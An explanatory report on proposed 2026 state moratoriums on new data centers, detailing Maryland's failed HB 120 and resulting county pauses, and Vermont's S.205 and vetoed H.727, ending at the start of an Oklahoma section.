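# State bills to pause new data centers in early 2026: Georgia, Maryland, New York, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia

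## What the bills proposed to pause, and where the idea came from

In early 2026, lawmakers in six US states proposed moratoriums, or temporary bans, on building new data centers. Data centers are buildings full of computer servers that run websites, cloud storage and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Democrats led the effort in Georgia, New York, Vermont and Virginia, and Republicans in Maryland and Oklahoma.

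The proposals departed from years of state policy, as more than three dozen states had passed incentives to attract data centers (New England Public Media, 2026). Five of the six proposals stalled. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year on July 14, 2026. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a paper for the research service of the US Congress, describes it as the first pause that any state imposed (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026).

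### Megawatts and households

A data center can be a closet of equipment in an office or a campus of a million square feet or more. Roughly half of its electricity runs the computing equipment. Most of the rest cools the servers, which turn the power they draw into heat. Floor area is a poor guide to the demands a data center places on its surroundings, so legislators who want to separate large sites from small ones usually do it by power, measured in megawatts (MW). The figure is usually the most electricity a site can draw at once.

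The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates 100 MW with the electricity use of about 80,000 US households. A constant supply of 100 MW delivers 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the average household uses 10,566. On the same basis, 50 MW serves about 40,000 households and 20 MW about 16,000. The International Energy Agency equates 100 MW with 100,000 households, which implies that each household uses less electricity than the US average. Both comparisons assume that a data center runs at full power all year, and many do not.

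AI has pushed these numbers up, partly because its chips use more power. The general-purpose processors used for ordinary computing draw 150 to 350 watts each, according to the Congressional Research Service. The graphics processors used to train AI models can draw up to 700 watts and run near their limit for long stretches. Developers also link hundreds or thousands of them to train one model, and an April 2025 estimate put the power needed to train a single large model at 25.3 MW. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and by 2027 one rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

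Traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA. The industry calls very large ones "hyperscale," a category that analysts commonly start at 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing hardware at a site in New Carlisle could draw about 1,037 MW, excluding cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin would pass 2,200 MW in 2028.

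So a bill's size threshold largely determines which data centers it would pause. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) covered only sites needing more than 100 MW of new load (a customer's demand on the grid) for AI. Oklahoma's bill also set its threshold at 100 MW, according to BillTrack50's *SB1488* (2026). A threshold that high exempts traditional data centers, while one of 20 MW would cover the larger ones. The Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026) had no size threshold.

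### Who approves a data center, and where a state can step in

No single office licenses a data center. A county or city decides whether its zoning allows the project and whether the builder gets a permit. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that towns, cities and counties can also ban construction by ordinance.

Federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act set many of the environmental requirements, but state agencies often issue the permits under federally delegated authority. Federal law also leaves most decisions about where to put power plants to the states. President Trump's July 2025 order to speed up federal permitting for data centers can therefore affect only part of the process.

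Data centers also need electricity, and most developers want to buy it from the local utility, which usually has a monopoly in its area. In return, the utility must serve everyone there at rates that a state utility commission approves, but it can make a large customer wait. According to Lawson and colleagues, the utility checks whether the new load could overwhelm the grid in the few hours of highest demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If it could, the customer waits for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. Some developers plan to avoid the wait by using their own power plants on or beside the site, but by mid-2026 only about 2 percent of the capacity announced for such plants was running.

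A state that wants a pause can intervene at any of these points, and the choice has consequences.

- **The builder.** Maryland's bill would have forbidden anyone to construct a data center. Vermont's went further along the timeline in both directions, covering site preparation at one end and operation at the other.
- **Local approval.** One of Georgia's two bills would have stopped every county and city from issuing permits for a data center, according to the summary in the Georgia Municipal Association's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026). Maryland's bill bound local governments as well, along with state agencies.
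- **State environmental permits.** Hochul's order works here. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes a halt to permits for projects of 50 MW or more. A town can presumably still rezone land for such a project, but the developer cannot get the state permits it needs.
- **Power.** Virginia's proposal tied new approvals to the supply of electricity for projects already in line. Texas acted on the same stage in August 2026, when its governor ordered a pause until officials had audited every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid.

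A pause on permits can be easier to put in place than a ban on building, since a governor may be able to order it through agencies that report to the governor. But it does not stop projects that already have their permits or never needed the kind of permit being paused.

### From county pauses to a national campaign

Towns and counties paused new data centers before state legislatures proposed doing so. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, counted at least 14 states with local moratoriums by mid-December 2025. Ruddock is advocacy director of the campaign group Free Press and favors such pauses, and the article does not list all 14 states. But States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) describes local pauses in three of the same states, so the general picture seems sound.

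St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centers in August 2025, among the first by any US city. At least eight Georgia towns and counties passed moratoriums that year, and a fourth Indiana county did so in early December. Prince George's County, Maryland, had a six-month pause by September. Residents there had organized against a hyperscale project in Landover. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who lived a mile from the site, had started a petition in June that gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

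Part of the anger was about secrecy. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement and negotiated with developers for more than a year, while residents learned of the project only weeks before a public meeting. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. Asking for more time is fairly modest when people find out that late. Ruddock presents most local moratoriums as short-term measures that give a community time to write lasting rules.

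A county's pause applies only within that county, and the county may not have the power to impose one. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they lacked the authority. There is less doubt about a state legislature's authority to impose a pause.

New York also set a state-level precedent in 2022, when it passed a two-year moratorium on permits for new cryptocurrency mines, a specialized kind of data center, while the state studied their environmental effects. The law targeted mining powered by fossil fuels. Anna Kelles, the Democrat who led the campaign for the moratorium in the state Assembly, later sponsored the 2026 data center bill.

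The demand went national on December 8, 2025, in a letter to Congress organized by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) announced more than 230 signatories, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Physicians for Social Responsibility. They wanted to stop new data centers from being approved or built nationwide until adequate regulations were in force. The letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), warned that tripling the number of data centers in five years would use as much electricity as about 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million households. It also blamed data centers for most of a 21.3 percent rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. That last claim is shaky because research cited by Lawson and colleagues traces the increases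 of 2019 to 2025 mainly to utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and withstand disasters.

Eight days later Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, endorsed the call. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, said he was likely the first member of Congress to do so. While the letter had emphasized power and water, Sanders talked about jobs lost to AI, children's development and the wealth of the people building it. He argued in a post reproduced by Futurism that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up". By February he recalled that critics had first treated the proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite", in a statement quoted in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* on the website of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

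Several groups of people, looking at similar projects and similar utility bills, probably arrived at the idea of a pause separately rather than taking it from this campaign. Maryland's Republican sponsors had requested their bill on October 24, more than six weeks before the letter. The list of signatories has about 50 groups from New York but none under Oklahoma or Vermont. Vermont's bill reached the state Senate three weeks after Sanders spoke, but the study it called for dealt mostly with electricity, water, land and local costs, and hardly at all with what AI might do to society.

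### The six filings

The proposals reached the legislatures within about five weeks of one another.

- **January 6, 2026: Vermont.** The Senate gave S.205, from Senator Becca White and four colleagues, its first reading and sent it to the Finance Committee.
- **January 9: Oklahoma.** The Oklahoma Legislature's *Bill Summary* (2026) for SB 1488, by Senator Sacchieri, carries this date. Formal introduction followed on February 2, and the bill went to committee the next day.
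- **January 14: Maryland.** Delegates Fisher, Chisholm, Morgan and Szeliga introduced House Bill 120. The Maryland General Assembly scheduled a committee hearing for February 3.
- **January 16: Georgia.** Representative Romman and three colleagues filed the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012*. It had its first reading on January 27 and its second on January 28, as FastDemocracy's *HB 1012* (2026) records. Also on January 28, other members introduced House Bill 1059, according to BillTrack50's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026).
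- **By February 6: Virginia and New York.** Virginia's bill was already pending when New York became the sixth state. Kelles sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly and Liz Krueger, another Democrat, in the Senate.

Later that month, policy analysts gave Vermont lawmakers the same count of six states. Moratoriums were a small part of the data center legislation that states were considering. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, compared with just over 200 in all of 2025. Many of the others dealt with tax breaks or who pays for grid upgrades.

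### How a bill dies without a vote

Any legislator can file a bill, and many bills fail without a vote of the full chamber. After the first reading, the chamber refers the bill to a committee, whose chair generally decides whether it gets a hearing and, if it does, whether members then vote on it. Many legislatures also set a "crossover" deadline, by which a bill must pass the chamber where it began to move to the other. A bill still in committee by then will usually not pass that year.

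A bill can die with little record of what happened. An earlier Vermont bill with the same number, S.205, would have prohibited an industrial solvent. The Senate read it and referred it to a committee on January 3, 2024, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no later action, only the status "Introduced - Dead". A defeat leaves more of a record. For example, a South Dakota Senate committee tabled a data center moratorium in February 2026 after it failed to pass.

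Many legislatures sit in two-year terms, and a bill left over from the first year can carry over into the second. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) gives the example of Georgia's House Bill 559, which would end a tax exemption for data centers. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2025, and it was still pending a year later. The moratorium bills in Georgia, Oklahoma and Vermont could not carry over because 2026 was the last year of the term in all three states, so sponsors who wanted to try again would have to file new bills in 2027. Where the rules do allow carryover, a committee can also reject a bill without voting against it by postponing it to the next session.

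## Maryland: a Republican ban until data centers bring their own power

Four Republican delegates sponsored House Bill 120 in the Maryland General Assembly, where Democrats control both chambers. They were Mark Fisher of Calvert County, Brian Chisholm of Anne Arundel, Matt Morgan of St. Mary's and Kathy Szeliga of Baltimore County, according to The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers*. They filed it as an emergency measure, which would have put the ban into force on the day of enactment but required the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber, including many Democrats. No senator filed a companion bill. No one had proposed anything similar in the previous three years, according to the Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026).

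### What the ban covered

The ban on building and approving data centers used the tax code's definition of a data center, which also helps determine who gets a sales tax exemption that Maryland created in 2020. The definition covers any building or group of buildings that houses computer systems, storage equipment and related infrastructure for handling "large amounts of data".

The bill set no size threshold, which left room for opponents to argue that the ban would cover small facilities too. NAIOP Maryland, a commercial real estate association, told legislators that it would apply even to the small server systems in many office buildings. That seems unlikely, since housing computers is not the main purpose of most office buildings. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce had a more plausible worry about smaller data centers at company headquarters and defense sites.

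The version of the bill that the Maryland General Assembly published would have exempted only construction that "has received all required federal, State, and local permits" before the law took effect. A developer who had zoning approval and a building permit but lacked one environmental permit would have had to stop. Existing data centers could have kept operating, because the ban covered only construction and approvals.

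### The condition for lifting it

The ban had no end date. It would have lapsed automatically if the General Assembly passed a second law that required both of the following:

- Every new data center must be co-located with (built beside) a new or existing natural gas plant, nuclear plant or "small module reactor". The usual term is small modular reactor, a compact nuclear reactor that manufacturers aim to build largely in factories.
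- The power plant must gain additional generating capacity that "meets or exceeds the data center's power needs".

The requirement for additional capacity matters because if a data center takes the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers must get their electricity elsewhere. Building as much new capacity as the data center needs avoids that problem, at least in principle. But the bill did not define "power needs," and even a plant large enough to meet a data center's highest demand will sometimes shut down for maintenance.

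Under HB 120, even a developer with the money and land to build a gas plant on site would have had to wait for the second law, which the legislature had no obligation to pass. Some witnesses thought the bill itself required data centers to bring their own power. Maryland Legal Aid (2026), a nonprofit law firm for low-income residents, told the committee that the bill required new data centers to co-locate with power plants. The second law also had to meet strict terms. It would not have lifted the ban if it exempted small data centers or let developers choose solar panels and batteries. Legislators could still have repealed the ban outright.

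Because the ban was open-ended, its fiscal effects were hard to estimate. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services expected no direct effect on state or local budgets but thought the indirect effects, including those on tax and fee revenue, would likely be significant. Their size would depend on how long the ban lasted.

### The February hearing

Thirty people and organizations signed up for the hearing on February 3, 2026, before the House Environment and Transportation Committee. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists five in favor, three in favor with amendments, three neutral and 19 against. Eleven of the opponents represented business, the construction trades, free-market groups or local government, and six represented environmental and climate groups, several of which wanted some kind of pause.

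The Data Center Coalition (2026), the industry's national association, argued that a ban would tell investors in every industry that Maryland might not stand behind its economic commitments. It acknowledged the exemption for permitted projects but still expected a "strong negative signal". It cited a report by the accounting firm PwC that attributed 40,560 Maryland jobs to the industry in 2023, of which 7,780 were direct and the rest were supported elsewhere in the economy. That is about four additional jobs for each one in a data center. The coalition's letter also gave a ratio of six, which may be a national average.

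The Eastern Atlantic States Regional Council of Carpenters, which represents more than 40,000 workers in six states and Washington, DC, objected that a blanket ban would eliminate a growing source of skilled jobs and apprenticeships. Frank Mahoney, its deputy political director, wrote that the ban would also stop local governments from negotiating wage standards and community benefits project by project. Letters from a plumbers' local and a pipe trades association made the same points in nearly the same sentences. Roger Manno, a lawyer whose practice includes data center campuses, submitted the carpenters' letter along with those of several other trade groups. The letters are probably better read as one coordinated objection than as several independent ones, though the jobs at stake were real.

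The Maryland Municipal League, which represents 161 local governments, also objected that the bill would stop towns from approving data centers they wanted. NAIOP Maryland argued that only the largest companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could afford to build a power plant with each data center. If that is right, the second law would have reopened Maryland to hyperscale projects while keeping out smaller ones, which put less strain on the grid.

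Food & Water Watch, which had organized the December letter calling for a national moratorium, also opposed HB 120. In written testimony, it supported an immediate pause in Maryland but objected to using one to encourage gas and nuclear plants. It said that "a legitimate moratorium bill" would also deal with water, electronic waste and noise. Food & Water Watch's *MD House Considering Bill Encouraging Gas & Nuclear to Power Data Centers* (2026), a statement from the day of the hearing, describes the bill as a route to more dirty energy. Nature Forward, writing for a coalition of more than 40 groups, similarly argued that solar power and batteries were the cheapest and fastest way to add supply and that the bill ignored them. HoCo Climate Action and Climate Mobilization Montgomery County also registered against the bill but filed no testimony to explain why.

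Some witnesses with much the same complaint signed up in favor with amendments. The river conservation group ShoreRivers said it would oppose the bill unless legislators removed the incentive for fossil fuels and added a time limit. The Science Policy and Diplomacy Group at Johns Hopkins (2026), whose members spoke for themselves and not the university, asked the committee to delete the co-location condition. They doubted that a plant beside a very large data center could meet its peak demand, and noted that co-location does not address water use for cooling. They proposed a simple statewide moratorium while legislators wrote broader rules. That might have won over some environmental opponents, but it is unclear whether the Republican sponsors would have wanted it.

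Maryland Legal Aid testified for the bill at Fisher's request. It said that its clients were already choosing between utility bills, groceries and rent, and that new data centers should not add to the strain while the state was still studying their effects. The legislature had ordered that study in December 2025 by overriding the governor's veto, with a report due on September 1, 2026. The Maryland Episcopal Public Policy Network also supported the bill, citing climate change, blackouts and the cost to poorer households. In its letter, the network described new gas plants as a serious challenge to Maryland's clean energy policies but did not mention that the bill favored such plants.

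The Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state agency that represents residential ratepayers, was neutral on HB 120, although it had recommended that data centers bring their own generation. Maryland shares its regional grid, PJM, with 12 other states and Washington, DC, and HB 120 could not affect data centers outside Maryland, where PJM forecast nearly all the growth in data center demand. By 2030, data centers in one part of Virginia could add about as much demand as all of Maryland has now.

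In comments for the fiscal note, the office also pointed out that a developer Maryland turned away might build elsewhere in the PJM region, where the data center's demand would still affect Maryland's electricity rates. This is probably the most serious objection to the bill on its own terms, because Maryland could have lost a project's tax revenue while its ratepayers gained little protection from the costs.

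### The law Maryland passed instead

HB 120 never left committee, and there appears to have been no committee vote before the session ended on April 13. The Data Center Alliance of Maryland's *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026) attributes this to "stiff opposition". The alliance is an industry coalition with an interest in taking credit, and most of the nearly 30 bills aimed at data centers that session failed, including proposals to repeal the sales tax exemption and to forbid officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. The Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Maryland General Assembly End-of-Session Report* (2026) describes members as generally more cautious about controversial proposals in an election year. It was also the last session of a four-year term, so another attempt would need a new bill in a newly elected legislature.

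Some ideas from the failed bills ended up in a broad energy law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act*. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed it in May 2026. The law also returns $100 million in surcharges to ratepayers, according to Pluribus News' *How a new law in Maryland targets energy affordability*.

For data centers, the main change is in who pays for the grid. A 2025 law required utilities to create a special rate so that very large customers would pay for the lines and equipment built to serve them. The rate applied only to customers with demand of at least 100 MW and a load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) above 80 percent. The People's Counsel had warned that this left out many data centers whose demand could still affect household bills. *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act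 of 2026*, a guide from the climate advocacy group CCAN Action Fund, explains that the new law lowers the thresholds to 25 MW and 60 percent. Traditional data centers top out at around 25 MW, so the special rate should now reach well beyond hyperscale sites.

Large customers must also register with the state's utility commission, report their water and energy use, and disclose duplicate requests to connect to the grid. The commission will publish only combined, anonymous figures in an annual report, so residents will not learn from it how much water a particular data center uses.

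The law contains a much weaker version of HB 120's central idea. Under a voluntary program, a large customer can get faster state permits and the right to build its own substations if it covers at least 80 percent of its capacity needs. It can count new local power plants, new batteries and demand response, which means cutting electricity use when the grid is short of supply. HB 120 would have kept data centers out until the state required them to match their full needs with new gas or nuclear capacity, while the new law lets them in whether or not they join the program. The program would not have ended HB 120's ban, because it requires neither co-location nor new generation.

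### Prince George's County and the sponsors' home counties

The state did not pause construction, but counties began to. On July 7, 2026, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium, the longest in Maryland at the time, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. None of HB 120's sponsors came from that county. Residents there had pressed for action because they opposed a plan for 4.1 million square feet of data centers at the former Landover Mall, and their petition had grown to almost 24,000 signatures.

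The resolution pauses building and grading permits for data centers, as well as preliminary plans to subdivide land for them, according to the agenda for the Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026) on June 29. The pause can end early if the council passes permanent rules, according to The Banner. The resolution added to a pause on permit applications that the county executive had ordered in September 2025 and extended several times. Krystal Oriadha, the council chair and a sponsor of the resolution, wanted a full ban and called the two-year pause a compromise. One member voted against the resolution because of the pause's length, and others abstained.

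Oriadha conceded that the county could not solve the problem of rates, "because the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in". David Lapp had given the People's Counsel's neutral testimony on HB 120, but he told Inside Climate News that the county pauses were useful because state and federal regulators had not yet finished the rules that would protect households from the costs. The state's new registry, for example, would not take effect until January 2027.

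Other counties acted over the summer. On July 28, Montgomery County adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centers of at least 25 MW (The Banner, 2026), the same threshold as the new state law. By September, Harford County had the state's only permanent county ban, according to *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026).

At least three of the sponsors' four home counties also had pauses by late September:

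- **Calvert (Fisher).** Commissioners approved a moratorium on August 18, according to Baltimore Fishbowl.
- **Anne Arundel (Chisholm).** The council voted unanimously on September 21 for a 15-month moratorium that exempts expansions of existing data centers, as Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, reports.
- **Baltimore County (Szeliga).** The council extended an existing moratorium by one year on September 22, according to Bansil (2026), in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*.

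Fisher had also been pressing Calvert's commissioners about secrecy. According to a press release from Fisher's office, published by The BayNet, a commissioner confirmed in December 2025 that the county had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a private company, but denied that the company was a data center. On March 3, 2026, an Amazon Web Services representative told the commissioners that the company was interested in possibly building a data center in the county, though Amazon said it had no formal plans. Fisher and the other sponsors had requested HB 120 well before either meeting, so this dispute cannot have prompted the bill.

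Calls for a statewide pause came again in August, this time from environmentalists. In its *MD State Data Center Moratorium Group Sign On Letter* (2026), Food & Water Watch asks legislators for a temporary moratorium until the state has assessed the harms and passed adequate laws. It argues that local governments approve nearly all data centers while everyone in Maryland feels the effects. In September, Moore set out a plan to regulate data centers but did not call for a pause, according to *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026).

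## Vermont: a pause to 2030, and the regulation bill that replaced it

Unlike Maryland's bill, Vermont's S.205 had an end date and a size threshold. Senator Becca White and four other Democrats (Seth Bongartz, Ruth Hardy, Joseph Major and Tanya Vyhovsky) proposed to bar anyone from operating or building an AI data center in Vermont, or preparing a site for one, before July 1, 2030. If the bill had passed that spring, the pause would have lasted about four years.

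### What S.205 covered

The bill's 100 MW threshold counted only new load for AI training, simulation, synthetic data generation or inference (running a trained model). Maria Royle, the legislative lawyer who presented the text to senators, said the definition came from President Trump's July 2025 permitting order.

That threshold is very high for Vermont, where statewide demand peaks at around 900 MW, according to Connecticut Public's *Concern over big data centers is growing* (2026). A 90 MW data center would have added about a tenth to that peak and still been exempt from the pause. A much larger one would also have been exempt if it used most of its power for ordinary cloud storage.

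The bill would have required the state's Public Utility Commission to investigate how AI data centers might affect Vermont and recommend rules for them. It listed nine subjects to study, plus a catch-all. The subjects included noise, the loss of land for farming and housing, good and bad effects on local jobs, and a way of dividing costs that would leave other ratepayers no worse off. The report was due on January 15, 2027, almost three and a half years before the pause would end. That left legislators four annual sessions to turn the findings into law, which seems generous. If they had finished early, they would also have had to repeal the pause to end it sooner, because the bill did not tie its end to the new rules.

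### Why a state with so few data centers considered a pause

Royle said Vermont had between two and four data centers, all of them traditional. *Vermont plugs into the data center conversation* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that at least three in the Burlington area used about 5 MW in total. Kerrick Johnson, commissioner of the state's Department of Public Service, knew of no current proposal for a large data center. Green Mountain Power, the state's biggest utility, had received one or two speculative inquiries over the years.

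White explained the bill to the Senate Finance Committee on January 15, 2026. Towns in White's district were already drafting their own bans, and White feared a patchwork of local rules. Elsewhere, small communities had ended up in long and expensive lawsuits against very large companies. White also said that one large AI data center could use 5 million gallons of water a day, and repeated the doubtful claim about electricity rates from the December letter to Congress. Bernie Sanders had called for a national pause a month earlier, but White focused mainly on what a small town could do if a developer arrived.

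A developer had come to St. Albans the year before. Sean Adkins, the town manager at the time, worked on two possible projects there, one of 8 to 12 MW and one of 50 MW. Both fell through because connecting to the grid would have cost around $30 million. S.205 would not have applied to either project.

Senator Randy Brock, a Republican on the committee, asked White whether the state could instead set conditions for data centers, so that it could still benefit from one. White answered that a House bill took that approach and that good statewide rules would make the moratorium unnecessary, but he doubted the rules would be in place before a developer arrived. He summed up the moratorium as "Let's stop now, come up with regulation later."

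The committee's chair, Ann Cummings, was wary of the proposal, comparing it to Vermont's ban on fracking, which the state had adopted despite having nothing to frack. Cummings wondered whether a moratorium might draw unwelcome attention from the Trump administration, and added that Vermont, unlike many states, had never deregulated its electric utilities and so had more control over a large new customer. At a later meeting Hardy, one of the bill's sponsors, asked whether a project of this size would need a permit under Act 250 anyway. Under that state land use law, district commissions review large developments for their effects on water, wildlife, traffic, schools and much else.

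People disagreed about how likely such a project was. Sam Chevalier, who studies power systems at the University of Vermont, thought high electricity prices and grid limits made large data centers "kind of a non-starter". Mark Sciarrotta, general counsel of the company that runs the state's transmission lines, told lawmakers that data centers made so much money that rates were not their main concern. The St. Albans case suggests that the cost of connecting to the grid may matter more than the price of power, at least for smaller projects.

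Green Mountain Power had modeled the effect of large data centers at five sites, including land beside the former Vermont Yankee nuclear plant. It found that a data center of 50 to 200 MW could lower costs for existing customers if it was the right size and in the right place, presumably because a big new customer would share the fixed costs of the grid. The utility also had an interest in this result, since it would gain a very large customer. The testimony raised concern in the town of Royalton, which was about to debate its own five-year moratorium. Bella O'Connor, a lawyer there, had thought of data centers as a distant possibility until hearing that utilities were already studying sites.

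S.205 never got a vote. The Finance Committee discussed it on four days. On February 11, a member suggested waiting to see what the House produced. At the last discussion, on February 18, the committee heard from the utility commission's legislative liaison.

### H.727: conditions in place of a pause

Representative Laura Sibilia, an independent from Dover, was the only sponsor of the House bill. Sibilia said it was not meant to prohibit data centers or discourage business. Sibilia (2026) writes in *Vermont’s Approach to Regulating Data Center Siting* that the aim is to have rules ready before a large project arrives, so that developers, utilities and towns know what to expect.

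H.727 covered any data center able to use 20 MW or more, whether or not it ran AI. The larger St. Albans project would have qualified. The final bill also counted separate sites as one facility if they operated as a single system, which would have made it harder to avoid the rules by splitting up a project. Existing data centers would have been covered only if they expanded past the threshold.

The House passed its version in March, and the Senate then rewrote much of it. Both versions appear in the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026):

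| Subject | House version, March | Final version, May |
|---|---|---|
| Costs to other ratepayers | Contract must "mitigate the risk" of "unwarranted costs" | Contract must insulate them from all costs |
| Length of the power contract | No minimum | At least 10 years |
| Renewable power on site | No requirement | As much as technically feasible |
| Fuel-burning backup generators | No specific limit | Emergencies only |
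| Payment for local energy projects | None | Annual |
| Water cooling | Closed loop (the same water recirculates) unless not feasible | Closed loop, or an approved system that uses no more water |

Under either version, a data center would have needed an Act 250 permit and a power contract approved by the utility commission. The contract would have had to require a minimum payment, even if the data center used less electricity than planned, and collateral to cover equipment that the utility might build and then not need. A senator had raised that last problem at the S.205 hearing by asking what would happen if a data center went bankrupt.

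The final bill would also have required each data center to take part in a virtual power plant, a network of batteries, generators and flexible equipment that software coordinates to support the grid. A site taking more than 150,000 gallons a day from rivers or lakes would have faced extra environmental assessments, and all such withdrawals would have had to stop in a drought. Owners would have filed public quarterly reports on each site's energy and water use, according to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed). Data centers; utilities; energy; land use; reporting* (2026). Maryland's new law, by contrast, makes only combined and anonymous figures public.

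The annual payment caused the most trouble. It would have equaled 60 percent of the data center's electricity use multiplied by a rate set in state law, and would have funded projects that cut fossil fuel use, near the data center where possible. On May 8, the day after the payment appeared in the published bill, TJ Poor of the Department of Public Service told senators that the department would oppose H.727 because of it. Poor estimated the payment at about $6 million a year. If that estimate was for a 20 MW data center running at full power, it comes to about 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour used, and a 100 MW site would have paid around $30 million a year.

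None of this slowed the bill much. The Senate's natural resources committee approved the stronger version 5–0, with support from both parties, according to *Vermont’s Data Center Bill Clears Senate Committee 5-0* by the Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG), which had lobbied for the bill. The full Senate backed it 26–3 on May 15, and the House accepted the Senate's changes on May 20 by a nearly unanimous voice vote.

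### The veto and the override vote

Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.727 on May 28. He gave two main reasons in a letter printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*. He wrote that Vermont could already prevent harm through Act 250, the utility commission, environmental permits and local zoning, and that the bill set an "unacceptable precedent" that could drive away other power-intensive industries, such as semiconductor manufacturing. He added that any new attempt should start from something closer to the House version, with substantial further changes.

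The second reason depends on how other companies would have read the bill. Its rules applied only to data centers, but a chipmaker might have worried that its own industry would be regulated next. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the offer to start again from the House version, which would also have created a new contract process and new water rules. Johnson, whose department is part of Scott's administration, had said in February that existing rules were sufficient but that strengthening them would be "prudent". The administration probably objected mainly to what the Senate added, especially the payment.

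The House failed to override the veto on May 29, the last day of the session. The Vermont Legislature's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2026) shows a vote of 83 to 52, with 15 members absent. An override needed two thirds of the votes cast, or 90 of 135. All 52 Republicans present voted to sustain the veto, and every Democrat, Progressive and independent present voted to override it. Even if all 15 absent members had voted to override, the total would have been 98 of 150, two votes short.

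In *Governor Scott's misguided data-center veto*, Kathleen James, the Democrat who chairs the House energy committee, accused the Republicans of having "flipped their votes". This can't be confirmed for each member, because the Senate's 26–3 vote was the only roll call before the veto. But the House was nearly unanimous on May 20, which would hardly have been possible without most of its Republicans.

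### Was the final bill too strong?

Some Republicans said afterward that the Senate had made the bill worse, according to VPIRG's *The data center bill excuse you may be hearing*. VPIRG replied that the House wording would have let data centers pass some of their costs on to households, because to "mitigate" a risk is only to reduce it. Its climate and energy director, Edgerly Walsh, conceded that existing law might be adequate "on paper" but argued that it had gaps, and that companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hire enough lawyers to find them. James said the bill closed one such gap by naming data centers in Act 250 itself, so that no project of 20 MW or more could avoid a review because of its location.

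The critics included Vermonters for a Clean Environment, an environmental group that had helped develop the House version. Its community and environmental health director wrote that the Senate's changes justified the veto. Despathy (2026), in *Extortion and pollution killed the data center bill*, objected to the annual payment and to what the article calls an unresolved loophole on water pollution. The Senate seems to have weakened one protection. The House version prohibited data centers from adding PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, to the water they discharged, while the final version relied on monitoring and discharge standards. But the final bill was clearly stricter than the House version on electricity costs and air pollution.

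Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers, opposed the whole approach and applauded the veto. It said H.727 would have met investors with "endless permitting, costly mandates, and punitive fees" while other states competed for their money. It described data centers as a proven source of jobs and tax revenue. Vermont's one concrete example offers modest support for the claim about jobs. Adkins expected the larger St. Albans project to create about 1,000 temporary construction jobs and 20 permanent ones.

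The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group that backed the bill, called it one of the strongest data center laws in the nation. After the veto, Adam Aguirre, a lawyer at the foundation, asked why Vermonters should bear the burden of facilities that can use more power than the entire state (Conservation Law Foundation, *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development*, 2026).

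S.205 and H.727 both died with the session, and VPIRG has promised to try again in 2027. In early September, Scott still said that Vermont needed no new rules for data centers. That same week Julie Moore, his natural resources secretary, told a committee of the US Congress that data center owners should help pay for the water infrastructure their facilities need. She was supporting a federal bill with some measures similar to those in H.727, which surprised two of the Vermont bill's leading supporters (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*). Meanwhile, some towns had begun to block data centers themselves, even though most people agreed that enormous ones were unlikely to come (McCallum, 2026, *Absent State Action, Vermont Towns Move to Block Data Centers*). White had warned about this patchwork in January.

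## Oklahoma: a Republican pause in a Republican state

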